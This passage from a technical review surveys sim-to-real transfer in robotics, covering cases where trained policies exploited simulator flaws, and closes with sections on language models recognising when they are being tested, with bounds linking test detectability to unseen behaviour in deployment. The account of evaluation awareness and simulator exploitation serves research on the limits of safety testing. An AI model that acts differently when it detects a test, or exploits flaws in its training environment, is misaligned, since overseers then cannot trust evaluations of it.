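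The test can detect a policy that depends on the particular simulators it was trained on, but not an error that all the simulators share, because the references benefit from that error too. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their family of simulators covers a real system. All of their policies lost more performance in the move to reality on the cart than on the plate, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

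In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) set a harder standard by comparing the policy from randomized training with the best possible policy for the real machine. In the simplest version, one of $M$ simulators matches the real machine exactly, and training finds the policy with the highest average score across all $M$.

The argument starts from some other policy that falls short of the best by at most $C$ in every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average score, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. No shortfall can be negative. Even if the whole of it falls on the simulator that matches reality, the shortfall there is at most

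$$M \times C$$

The guarantee weakens as the family grows, because a policy can do well on average across the family but badly on the machine where it is deployed.

To make $C$ small, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that uses its memory to work out how the machine behaves and then acts accordingly. For a finite family of simulators, they prove that the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps $H$. A run a hundred times longer has only about ten times the shortfall, so the loss per step shrinks. If every pair of simulators behaves measurably differently in at least one situation, the shortfall grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. Without memory, the policy cannot work out which machine it has, and in the worst case its loss per step never shrinks. OpenAI's hand performed poorly without memory, which is consistent with the theorem.

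For continuous quantities such as friction, no random draw will match reality exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the factor $M$ with one divided by the probability that a draw lands close to the real machine, and add a small term for the remaining mismatch. The resulting bound becomes very large under wide randomization. If ten independent quantities each have a 20% chance of landing close enough, all ten do so in about one draw in ten million, and the bound multiplies $C$ by ten million. OpenAI randomized many more quantities and the hand still worked, so the bound must be extremely loose for ordinary physics. It is loose because it also covers families in which neighbouring simulators may require unrelated behaviour, whereas friction slightly above or below the real value usually requires much the same grip.

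The proofs assume that in every simulator some policy can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues regard this as natural for robots and give the example of repositioning a mechanical arm. They also prove that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible result. A policy identifies the machine by trying things, and if a single attempt can end the run, the policy may never use what it learns. The assumption fits two of the three cases badly, because a dropped block or a crashed drone ended the run. ANYmal comes closer to meeting it, because one of its policies could get up after a fall.

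The theorems do not explain why the hand and the drones succeeded. Like Muratore and colleagues, Chen and colleagues assume that the real machine belongs to the family of simulated machines, which was not true of the hand.

### When no setting of the simulator is right

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, drop this assumption and allow a simulator that is wrong at every setting. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ be the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. For a task of $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, a standard result says that the best policy in simulation loses at most

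$$2H^2\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$$

points in reality compared with the best real policy. This is closely related to the worst-case bound that Dann and colleagues use, and for long tasks it likewise demands a nearly perfect simulator.

They also prove a limit in the other direction. An example is a lock with two options at each of 20 steps, which opens only if every choice is correct. The simulator is accurate until the last step, where it is wrong about what the open lock leads to, so the policy that performs best in simulation picks the incorrect option every time. On the real lock, that policy never gets near the step that would expose the mistake. Adding random moves hardly helps, because 20 correct choices in a row occur by chance about once in a million attempts.

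In such worst cases, direct transfer with some random exploration leaves a loss of at least $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}/32$ unless the number of real attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task. Direct transfer can therefore be good enough when a team will accept losses comparable to the simulator's error, scaled for task length, but it does not reliably get much below that. In the lock example, the loss arises because the simulator undervalues a good policy, so training never chooses it. This is not exploitation, since the policy that training does choose may perform exactly as predicted. Keeping exploitation small thus does not guarantee a policy close to the best.

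As a remedy, Wagenmaker and colleagues propose using the simulator to train a varied set of exploring policies instead of a finished policy. They run these policies on the real machine with some random moves and learn the task from the resulting data. Reaching an interesting state usually takes less precision than completing the task. They prove that if the simulator is accurate enough for the exploring policies to get close to the relevant states, the number of real attempts grows only polynomially.

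In one experiment, a real robot arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even with randomized friction and noisy observations. The standard approach still failed in all six runs after further training on real data. When the real data came from 15 exploratory policies, the arm learned the task in all six runs. The comparison is small, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. This method is not zero-shot transfer, because the robot has to make exploratory mistakes in reality. Such mistakes do little damage with a puck on a table but would do much more with a racing drone.

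### Training the simulator against an adversary

Instead of making the policy tolerate errors, Dann and colleagues try to find the errors a policy could exploit and remove them from the simulator. They set up a contest in which one player picks a policy and the other adjusts the simulator:

$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|E(\pi)\right|$$

The policy player searches for the behaviour whose simulated score is most inaccurate, and the other player corrects the simulator for that behaviour. Because the error is measured as an absolute value, the search also covers errors that make a good policy look bad, as in the lock example.

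Searching every policy for the largest error in its simulated score would be impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A neural network critic learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. A second policy then earns reward for reaching situations where that error is large. Dann and colleagues prove that the error in any policy's simulated score is at most a constant times the largest total one-step error that a policy can accumulate in the real system. The algorithm collects real data along the second policy's high-error paths, retrains the simulator and repeats.

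The constant depends on how sharply a policy's expected score changes when its state changes slightly. The score may change gradually on open ground, but at the edge of a racing gate a centimetre can separate a clean pass from a crash. The bound would therefore be weak exactly where an optimizer is likely to steer the policy.

In their first set of experiments, Dann and colleagues trained simulators of five standard control tasks on data that under-represented difficult situations, such as ground contact or a joint reaching its limit. They compared their adversarial method with ordinary training, which optimizes average accuracy. A gain above 1 in the table means the adversarial method had the smaller error.

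| Task | Ordinary error, difficult regions | Adversarial error, difficult regions | Gain there | Gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 | 1.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 | 1.73 |

The pendulum's simulator got worse on average but improved most in the difficult regions, which Dann and colleagues see as accuracy moving to where it matters. But the ordinary method learned only from the initial, biased data, while the adversarial method kept adding samples from regions where its simulator performed poorly. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, could come from the extra data. Giving the ordinary method the same number of additional samples, chosen at random, would have shown how much the adversary contributed.

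The second set of experiments comes closer to testing exploitation. Each method had a million steps in the target environment to build a simulator. A new policy then trained only in that simulator, with nothing to discourage it from exploiting the simulator's errors, and ran in the target environment. Policies trained in the adversarial simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks. Those trained in simulators fitted for average accuracy on data from a reward-seeking policy did badly on three of the four. Both methods had the same budget this time, but they differed in both the data they collected and how they fitted the simulator.

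The target environment was a physics simulator in all of these experiments, so the result is unconfirmed on real hardware. A million steps would take nearly three hours on a robot acting a hundred times a second, whereas Swift's correction used 50 seconds of flight. The policy would spend much of that time searching for situations that the simulator predicts badly, and on a legged robot or a drone many of these would likely be falls and collisions. In the five accuracy tests, the researchers could also sample from any state, which is impossible on hardware.

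The adversary also needs limits. On the hopper task, Dann and colleagues tested different caps on the weight the method could put on difficult samples. The error in difficult regions was 0.077 with a cap of 3 and 0.119 with a cap of 10. The higher cap also made the error vary much more between runs, though it was still below the 0.140 of ordinary training.

### The price of containment

Randomization lengthens training, as it did for OpenAI's hand, and training may fail if the ranges are too wide. In *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021), Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues attribute such failures to updates that mix experience from different simulators. A change that helps in one simulator can hurt in another, so the updates become erratic. They instead train a separate teacher policy in each of several random simulators, then train a single student to imitate all the teachers. Of three simulated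 walking and hopping tasks, ordinary randomization worked on at most one, while each of the other three approaches worked on at least two. The student matched or beat the alternatives, but its results varied a lot, which Brosseit and colleagues attribute to ranges that were still too broad.

Even successful training can produce an overcautious policy. Muratore and colleagues tested a method that concentrates training on the simulators where a policy does worst. The resulting policy handled difficult conditions such as low friction better, but performed somewhat worse under normal ones. The Delft drones trained with wider ranges were also slower, although other changes may have contributed. The square-bracketed term in the penalty calculation represents the same effect, in which protection against errors that a policy might exploit also makes the best policy look worse than it is.

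Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), of the humanoid-robot company Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that the effort to make simulators realistic has a drawback they call simulator lock-in. A team that has spent months matching one simulator to its robot rarely has the resources to repeat the work for another, so it is limited to whatever that simulator does well.

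They also complain that accurate physics can stop a heavy robot from learning at all. Training begins with random target positions for the joints. These make a light robot stutter, and the stutter develops into quick little steps and then walking. A heavier robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up. If an engineer enlarges a robot by a factor $c$ in every direction, the required stiffness grows as $c^4$, while the available motor torque grows only as $c^3$. A robot twice the size therefore has half as much torque relative to the stiffness it needs, and random targets quickly drive its motors to their limits. Realistic stiffness leaves little useful exploration, but lowering it produces a policy that transfers badly.

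Morgenstein and colleagues propose learning the movement first in an easy simulator, which in their case had no joint friction, delays, torque limits or speed limits. While the first policy trained there, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully validated simulator with realistic control settings, rewarding it for matching the predicted poses. The new policy ran on Apptronik's Apollo humanoid without further training.

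A policy trained without physical limits may learn movements that no real robot can make, and the easy simulator for Apollo was even more idealized than the ideal motor model that had failed on ANYmal. Under the proposal, this is largely acceptable because the first policy never controls the robot. Only its poses carry over to a second policy, which has to reproduce them with realistic motors. If the first policy learns an impossible leap, the second should fail to copy it, which wastes time but does not endanger the robot. The protection still comes from the validated simulator, so a team still has to make the measurements that Morgenstein and colleagues find so burdensome, though perhaps for only one simulator.

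They describe a single robot and do not compare their method with training directly in the validated simulator, so the size of the drawback they object to is unknown. They also write that careful measurement has replaced heavy randomization in practice. That may be true of large humanoids, but the Delft team used heavy randomization to win its drone race in 2025.

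## Policies that did exploit their simulators, and whether the successes are a fair sample

None of the walking, hand or drone projects measured how much exploitation its training produced. Two other projects came close, one with a robot that drives around a room and one in a video game. In both, the researchers ran the same policies in the simulator and in the real setting, saw that the scores differed, and found a change that reduced the difference.

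### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator built from 3D scans of real buildings. In 2019, a public competition run entirely in Habitat required software agents to reach a point knowing only its distance and direction. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the agents that did best in the competition would also do best on a robot.

They set up cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout into Habitat. They then trained nine agents on scans of other buildings, with different sensors and simulator settings. Each agent drove five routes three times in each layout, both in the replica and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. That made 810 runs, and the 405 on the robot took 40.5 hours.

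With the competition's settings, the correlation between the agents' simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score also takes account of the route:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

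Here $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path taken. The correlation for this score was 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

Kadian and colleagues found the cause in how Habitat handled collisions with walls. An agent that drives into a wall in Habitat slides along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line between its endpoints, even if the line passed through the wall. Agents learned to scrape round corners and got credit for shortcuts that no robot could take.

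The team then tried 22 versions of the test simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The best version had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five.

These final correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the version that gave the best result for these same nine agents. With only nine agents, the estimates are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.55 and 0.75, and a measured correlation of 0.844 with a true one between about 0.41 and 0.97. The researchers could also see the agents sliding, which is better evidence of exploitation than the correlations are.

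Six of the nine agents had trained with sliding switched off, so the data from Kadian and colleagues also allow something close to the comparison that was missing for ANYmal's failed motor models. The table averages the SPL scores they give for each agent.

| Agents | Lab replica, sliding on | Lab replica, sliding off | Real lab | Scanned buildings, sliding on | Scanned buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
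| 3 trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 6 trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The competition's settings overestimated the performance of agents trained with sliding by 0.16 and of the others by 0.08. Exploitation would produce a larger drop like this in policies trained with the flaw. Yet the agents trained with sliding did slightly better in the real lab than the others, although Kadian and colleagues write that such policies "fail disastrously" in the real world. The room may be part of the reason. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that the room's obstacles were large boxes, its floor was even, and it had no doors or other narrow passages. In the more cluttered scanned buildings, the agents trained with sliding did clearly worse once they could no longer slide, but that test was in simulation. These agents had also trained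 without movement error, so sliding may not be the only cause of the differences.

Switching sliding off in the test simulator made it better at predicting which agents would drive well. It didn't improve any robot's driving, because the team retrained none of the agents. The best simulator for testing also may not be the best one for training. Among the six agents trained without sliding, the one trained with more movement error did better on the robot for each type of sensor, even though the test simulator predicted best with no movement error. But the team trained no agent with both sliding and movement error switched off, so it never tried the best test settings for training.

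### The flaw that stayed switched on

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf report in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) that sliding was still Habitat's default years later. They studied agents that have to find the place where a photograph was taken. Most of the published code they examined had sliding off, but one successful method, FGPrompt, had left it on. An agent of that design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding, and in 31.7% without it. A larger agent, whose vision network was first trained to work out the relative position of two views, dropped only from 90.5% to 81.7%.

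An agent can still learn useful skills in a flawed simulator while learning to exploit it. When Monaci and colleagues turned sliding off, the FGPrompt-style agent that had trained with it succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, far more than the agent that had never been able to slide. Further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%. They suggest that an inexperienced agent that can't slide gets stuck so often that it rarely sees its goal and learns little about recognising it. The larger agent already had that skill, and it did better after training without sliding (81.7%) than after training with it (59.5%). All of these tests were in simulation.

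### Cheating a learned model of a game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a simulator that was a neural network. The task, from the video game Doom, is to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

One network was trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Researchers call a learned simulator like this a *world model*. The policy trained entirely inside the world model and then played the actual game, which stands in for reality here.

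In some runs of early experiments, the policy moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. It could also extinguish fireballs as they formed by moving in certain ways. The actual game doesn't work like this. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the policy could read the world model's internal state, which is like seeing the game engine's memory. They add that such policies usually reach situations far from the recorded data, where the model is wrong. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, so keeping a policy small is evidently not enough to prevent exploitation.

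Their remedy was to make the world model less predictable. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible next images, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks from them. For a policy trained at each temperature, the table gives the average score and standard deviation over 100 rounds of the actual game.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
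|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

By the definition used here, the first row shows ordinary model error, though it looks like extreme exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the policy does. Every policy gets a nearly perfect score, so training can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the result plays no better than chance. The gap of 277 steps at 1.00 is more likely a sign of exploitation, because the policy's behaviour did affect its score at that setting.

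At 1.15, the policy did better in the actual game than in the world model, because the simulated fireballs were harder to dodge than the real ones. This extra difficulty leaves room for error, as do the undersized gates in the Delft team's simulator. At 1.30, the simulator became too difficult to learn from, and the actual score dropped by about a third, to just above the passing mark. But the scores varied much less, which could make this policy preferable where a bad run would have serious consequences.

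Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the actual game at every setting to learn that 1.15 was best. A bad setting does no harm in Doom, but each of the first two rows would mean a crash if the policy flew a drone. A small re-creation by cybertronai in a toy dodging game supports the main finding, since transfer collapsed without the added noise. The re-creation also limited each imagined game to 40 steps, because the recorded games lasted about 22 on average and the model's errors build up over time.

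### Robots trained inside video models

World models for robots now often generate video, predicting what the cameras will show next from the current images and a planned movement. *WoVR* (2026) describes how training can go wrong when the model generates a convincing video of a success that would not have happened in reality, because training then rewards the movements that led to it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a fixed world model gets less reliable as training proceeds, because it fails most often in situations that only a changed policy reaches.

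In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that in several runs with the world models they used for comparison, the policy exploited false predictions, and its success rate rose inside the model but fell on a real robot arm. They blame the usual training data, in which people demonstrate tasks and mostly succeed. A model trained on few failures predicts too few of them, which an optimizer can exploit. They instead let the robot play, sometimes overnight, with a language model suggesting things to try. With six hours of data from each source, the model trained on play had about 18% less visual error than the one trained on demonstrations when predicting missed grasps, but only 2% less when predicting successes.

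Policies trained in the play-based model improved real-world success rates by up to 65% over the starting policy. Yin and colleagues tested each version of a policy 20 times on the arm, so any one success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *World-VLA-Loop* that their policy for pushing a cube with a robot arm first learned to exploit the world model. They reduced the problem by recording the new policy on the real arm, retraining the world model on those recordings and then training the policy again. After two rounds, success rates on the two real tasks had risen by 26.6 and 36.7 percentage points. The exploitation appeared on the task where the world model was less accurate. The model classified success or failure correctly in 78% of 50 test cases for pushing the cube, compared with 94% for placing a cup.

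*HaWMPO* (2026) also accounts for false predictions during training, and it raised a G1 robot's average success rate on two tasks from 67.5% to 80.0%. This gain is measured against the original policy, so it doesn't show how much exploitation the method prevented.

Not every policy trained on a learned model noticeably exploits it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual scores on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests the differences were small because the method looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so an error has little time to grow. It adds that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

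### A proof that exploitation is nearly always possible

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) approaches the question mathematically. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected score in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected score in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

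In other words, the policy that is actually worse scores higher in the model. The nine reversed pairs in Habitat fit this definition, unless the reversals were due to chance in the trials.

The paper proves that if policies can change their behaviour over time in any way, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or either the model or the real environment gives every policy the same score. It also proves this for smaller sets of policies that include every slight variation on some policy. A finite set of policies may or may not contain an exploitable pair, and the paper gives no general condition that rules one out.

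This result is compatible with containment because its definition of exploitation is much broader than the one used here. One pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to count, even if both perform badly and no training procedure would choose either. The difference in their real scores can also be tiny. ANYmal's simulator must have ranked many pairs of gaits wrongly, and the robot still walked. The theorem therefore rules out a simulator that no policy could exploit, but it doesn't establish how often training finds a reversal that matters. The paper begins to address this by defining a weaker form of exploitation and deriving a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan in the model without this kind of exploitation.

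### Which attempts become known

ANYmal, the cube-turning hand and the racing drones became well known because they worked. Unlike medical researchers running clinical trials, robotics teams don't usually register their attempts in advance, so there is no count of the failures. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 attempted transfers succeed, and that teams publish 80% of their successes and 10% of their failures. The literature would then contain 16 successes and 8 failures, and a reader would conclude that transfer works two times out of three.

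Repairs made before the final test have a similar effect. If a team fixes what went wrong and retrains the policy after each failed test on the robot, and each test has a 30% chance of success, the team has an 83% chance of succeeding within five tests. Both figures are useful, but a paper that reports only the last test gives neither. Published accounts describe such repairs, including Miki and colleagues' rebuilt stairs and the randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber added after their initial experiments.

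Some reported successes were also selected using tests outside the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's best score comes from the temperature setting that did best in the actual game, and *HuGo* identified its best humanoid programs through the same hardware trials that it reports. This is a sensible way to find a working policy, but it makes the reported result a poor guide to how an untested policy from the same simulator would perform.

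Researchers also choose tasks that they can simulate and measure. Kadian and colleagues used boxes partly because LoCoBot's laser scanner and camera could both detect them, whereas tables and chairs have only thin legs at the scanner's height. They also made the agents turn in steps of 30 degrees instead of the competition's 10, since frequent stops and starts made the robot's position harder to track. These choices suited their purpose of comparing simulation with reality, but Kadian and colleagues warn against using the room to measure how well robots navigate.

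Papers do report failures, but often as baselines that make another method look good. Muratore and colleagues' policies trained in a single simulator failed every trial with the pole on a cart, and their paper recommends randomization. *RESET*'s 33% success rate on a humanoid is unusual because it is one of the paper's own main results. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021) cites a navigation benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues in which agents trained in simulation did far worse when the benchmark degraded what they saw and how they moved.

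Stories of exploitation are a selected sample too, because people retell the memorable cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), for example, retells an eight-year-old case of a policy that put out fireballs by walking in the right way. People rarely retell the many training runs in which the policy had no such trick to find. The number of famous exploits is therefore poor evidence of how common exploitation is, just as the number of famous robots is poor evidence of how often it is contained.

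### What selection leaves intact

A single genuine success is enough to show that a strongly trained policy can work despite a flawed simulator, no matter how many failures went unpublished. But selective publication undermines the claim that the next attempt will probably work, which someone would need to establish before relying on the same methods elsewhere.

Comparisons within a project are less exposed to bias from unpublished failures. When OpenAI's team removed randomization, the hand's median fell from 13 rotations to none. Both results came from the same hand, simulator and paper, so unpublished failures by other laboratories can't have produced the difference. The same is true of the comparison between motor models for ANYmal, which could not take a step with some of them.

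Such comparisons have their own bias, because a team has more reason to tune the method it is proposing than the version it expects to fail. This is less of a concern for Hwangbo and colleagues, who spent more than a week on their hand-built motor model. A harder problem is that these tests start from a system that works. They can show that it stops working without a certain ingredient, but not how many other systems had the same ingredient and still failed.

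Separate teams have had similar successes, which makes it less likely that the first results were flukes or depended on some peculiarity of one laboratory. Handa and colleagues got a robot hand to turn a cube using a different hand and physics engine from OpenAI's, *KlaskTron* again found that a learned motor model beat randomization of idealized physics, and teams in Zurich and Delft both beat champion drone pilots. These projects changed the machine and much of the method, so they are not exact repeats. The nearest thing to an exact repeat, OpenAI's rerun of its own 2018 policy on a modified hand, went much worse than the original. Other teams may also have tried the same things and published nothing, so even a long list of successes doesn't give a success rate.

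### What a fair success rate would need

To measure how often transfer works, researchers would have to list the attempts before knowing their results. The tasks would have to be chosen by people who hadn't checked which ones the simulator handles well, and success on each task would have to be defined in advance. Teams would report their first run on the real machine separately from later ones, log every repair to the simulator and the reason for it, and count abandoned projects as failures. A random sample of about 100 attempts at the kind of project in question would be enough to estimate the success rate to within 10 percentage points.

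Kadian and colleagues planned a competition that would have provided part of this. Entrants would upload their software and an automated system would run it on a real robot, so every entry, including the bad ones, would have a real-world score. At the pace of their own experiment, testing 100 agents would take 450 hours on the robot, or about eleven working weeks. The results would still describe only one robot and one kind of task, so estimating a rate for sim-to-real transfer in general would take many such competitions.

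## When a policy can tell the simulation from reality

In the robot cases, the policy had no reason to act one way in simulation and another on the real machine, and the evidence from even a fair count of transfer attempts would depend on this. ANYmal's policy received all its training rewards in a simulator, so treating the real robot differently could not have earned it more. Large language models differ because developers use pre-release tests to decide how to train and release them, and the models can often tell such tests from ordinary use.

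### The largest possible gap between test and use

Suppose someone runs one fixed policy many times in simulation and many times in reality, and keeps a complete record of each run, or *episode*, including every observation and action. The *total variation distance* between the two settings is the largest difference in probability for any set of episodes $A$:

$$D = \sup_A \left|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right|$$

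The episodes in which the robot falls form one such set, as do those in which a software agent deletes a file its user wanted to keep. Since $D$ is the largest difference for any set, the probability of any behaviour is at most $D$ higher in reality than in simulation, however the policy works internally.

The same number measures how well an observer could tell the two settings apart. Mix equal numbers of real and simulated episodes, and let a classifier label an episode "real" whenever it belongs to $A$. Its accuracy is

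$$\tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{real}}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right]$$

The best possible classifier uses the set that makes the last bracket equal to $D$, so its accuracy is $(1+D)/2$. If that accuracy is 55%, then $D$ is 0.10, and the failure rate in reality can be at most 10 percentage points higher than in simulation. At 90% accuracy, the failure rate could be up to 80 points higher, so the bound gives almost no assurance. The table applies this bound to a policy that fails in 2% of simulated episodes.

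| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | Distance $D$ | Highest possible failure rate in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 12% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 42% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 82% |

The bound is hard to use for reassurance. A trained classifier may have missed a cue, so its accuracy only gives a minimum value for $D$. The bound is even harder to use for rare failures. It guarantees that a failure's probability is at most 0.0001 higher in reality than in simulation only if the best possible classifier is right no more than 50.005% of the time.

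OpenAI's robot hand was far from that. Its fully randomized policy reached the limit of 50 rotations in at least half of its simulated trials but in only one of ten real ones. An observer who labelled every 50-rotation trial "simulated" and every other trial "real" would have been right at least about 70% of the time, though this figure is rough because there were only ten real trials. The hand still worked, which is possible because $D$ is only an upper limit on how much the policy's behaviour can differ between simulation and reality. If every real camera image had a speck of dust and no simulated one did, $D$ would be 1, but a policy that ignored the dust would act the same in both.

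Memory across episodes loosens the limit. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) applies the same inequality to tests for detecting tampering with a deployed model, and shows that the distance for $N$ independent samples is at most $N$ times the distance for one. If the distance is 0.01 for one episode, it could be up to 0.30 for an agent that remembers 30 episodes.

Testers also have trouble detecting a model that behaves differently only on rare inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model for which those inputs make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test. On a single test, the total variation distance between its output distribution and a harmless model's is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the distance over a hundred independent tests is at most 0.10, so a tester who initially thought the two models equally likely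 could identify the right one at most 55% of the time.

### The same ability helps a robot

A robot often does better when it can work out what kind of environment it is in. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the hand's policy a memory for this purpose, and the memory came to encode the block's size. A policy that behaves well only during tests needs the same ability as one that grips harder after the block has slipped. Both infer something about their surroundings from past observations and act on it.

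Taking away the memory would make both harder, but it would also remove most of the hand's skill. The training made the memory harmless. The real hand's soft fingertips may well have behaved unlike anything in simulation, but no reward had ever depended on detecting that difference. The policy could still make mistakes. Some blocks fell shortly after a trial began, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy may have misidentified some aspect of its environment.

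Language models also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary conversation without being deliberately taught to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in the internal activations of six openly available models. In the two models for which they had checkpoints from successive stages of training, the activations already separated test questions from ordinary conversation after the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, and separated them better after fine-tuning on example answers.

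### Making reality look like one more simulation

Domain randomization is meant to make the real machine look to the policy like one more simulator. Suppose there are 100 equally likely simulators, all easy to tell apart, and one matches reality exactly. An observer could still tell real episodes from simulated ones with 99.5% accuracy, because only 1% of simulated episodes come from the matching simulator. $D$ is therefore 0.99, which makes the bound useless.

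The policy is still well prepared for reality. It can tell that its environment matches simulator 37, but not whether that environment is simulated or real, because both produce the same observations. It will therefore act in reality as it does in that simulator. If it fails in 0.1% of simulated episodes overall, the argument behind Chen and colleagues' bound shows that its failure rate in reality is at most 100 times that, or 10%.

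Randomization therefore needs to ensure that the policy never encounters evidence in reality that it could not also have encountered in training, even if an outside observer could still tell simulation from reality. The screw holes in OpenAI's robot hand broke that condition, though nothing suggests that the policy used them to recognise reality.

In a related method, developers of language models build tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its most capable released model, describes a test based on 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. To check the realism, OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each simulated run with the original and pick the real one. It picked the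 simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

The best possible judge of such pairs is right at least $(1+D)/2$ of the time. If no judge could beat Sol's 57.4%, $D$ would be at most about 0.15. That margin of 15 percentage points is still more than 200 times the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in Astra's runs, which was 0.063%, or 34 runs. The calculation is only a rough guide. Other models had produced the original runs, so Sol may have picked up differences between models as well as flaws in the simulation, and a stronger judge might notice more.

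An environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be recognisable as artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds each generation better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A robot's simulator doesn't have this problem while the robot and its policy stay the same.

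### How well language models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody seemed to need the answer for a practical task. The models' AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The paper cites an earlier benchmark (Needham et al., 2025) on which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

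These scores imply a minimum distance between the two sets of transcripts:

$$D \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUROC})}$$

An AUROC of 0.89 requires $D$ to be at least 0.53, so the bound would allow a behaviour to be more than 50 percentage points more likely in one set than in the other. Some of that distance exists because test questions and real conversations are often about different subjects, not because of testing itself.

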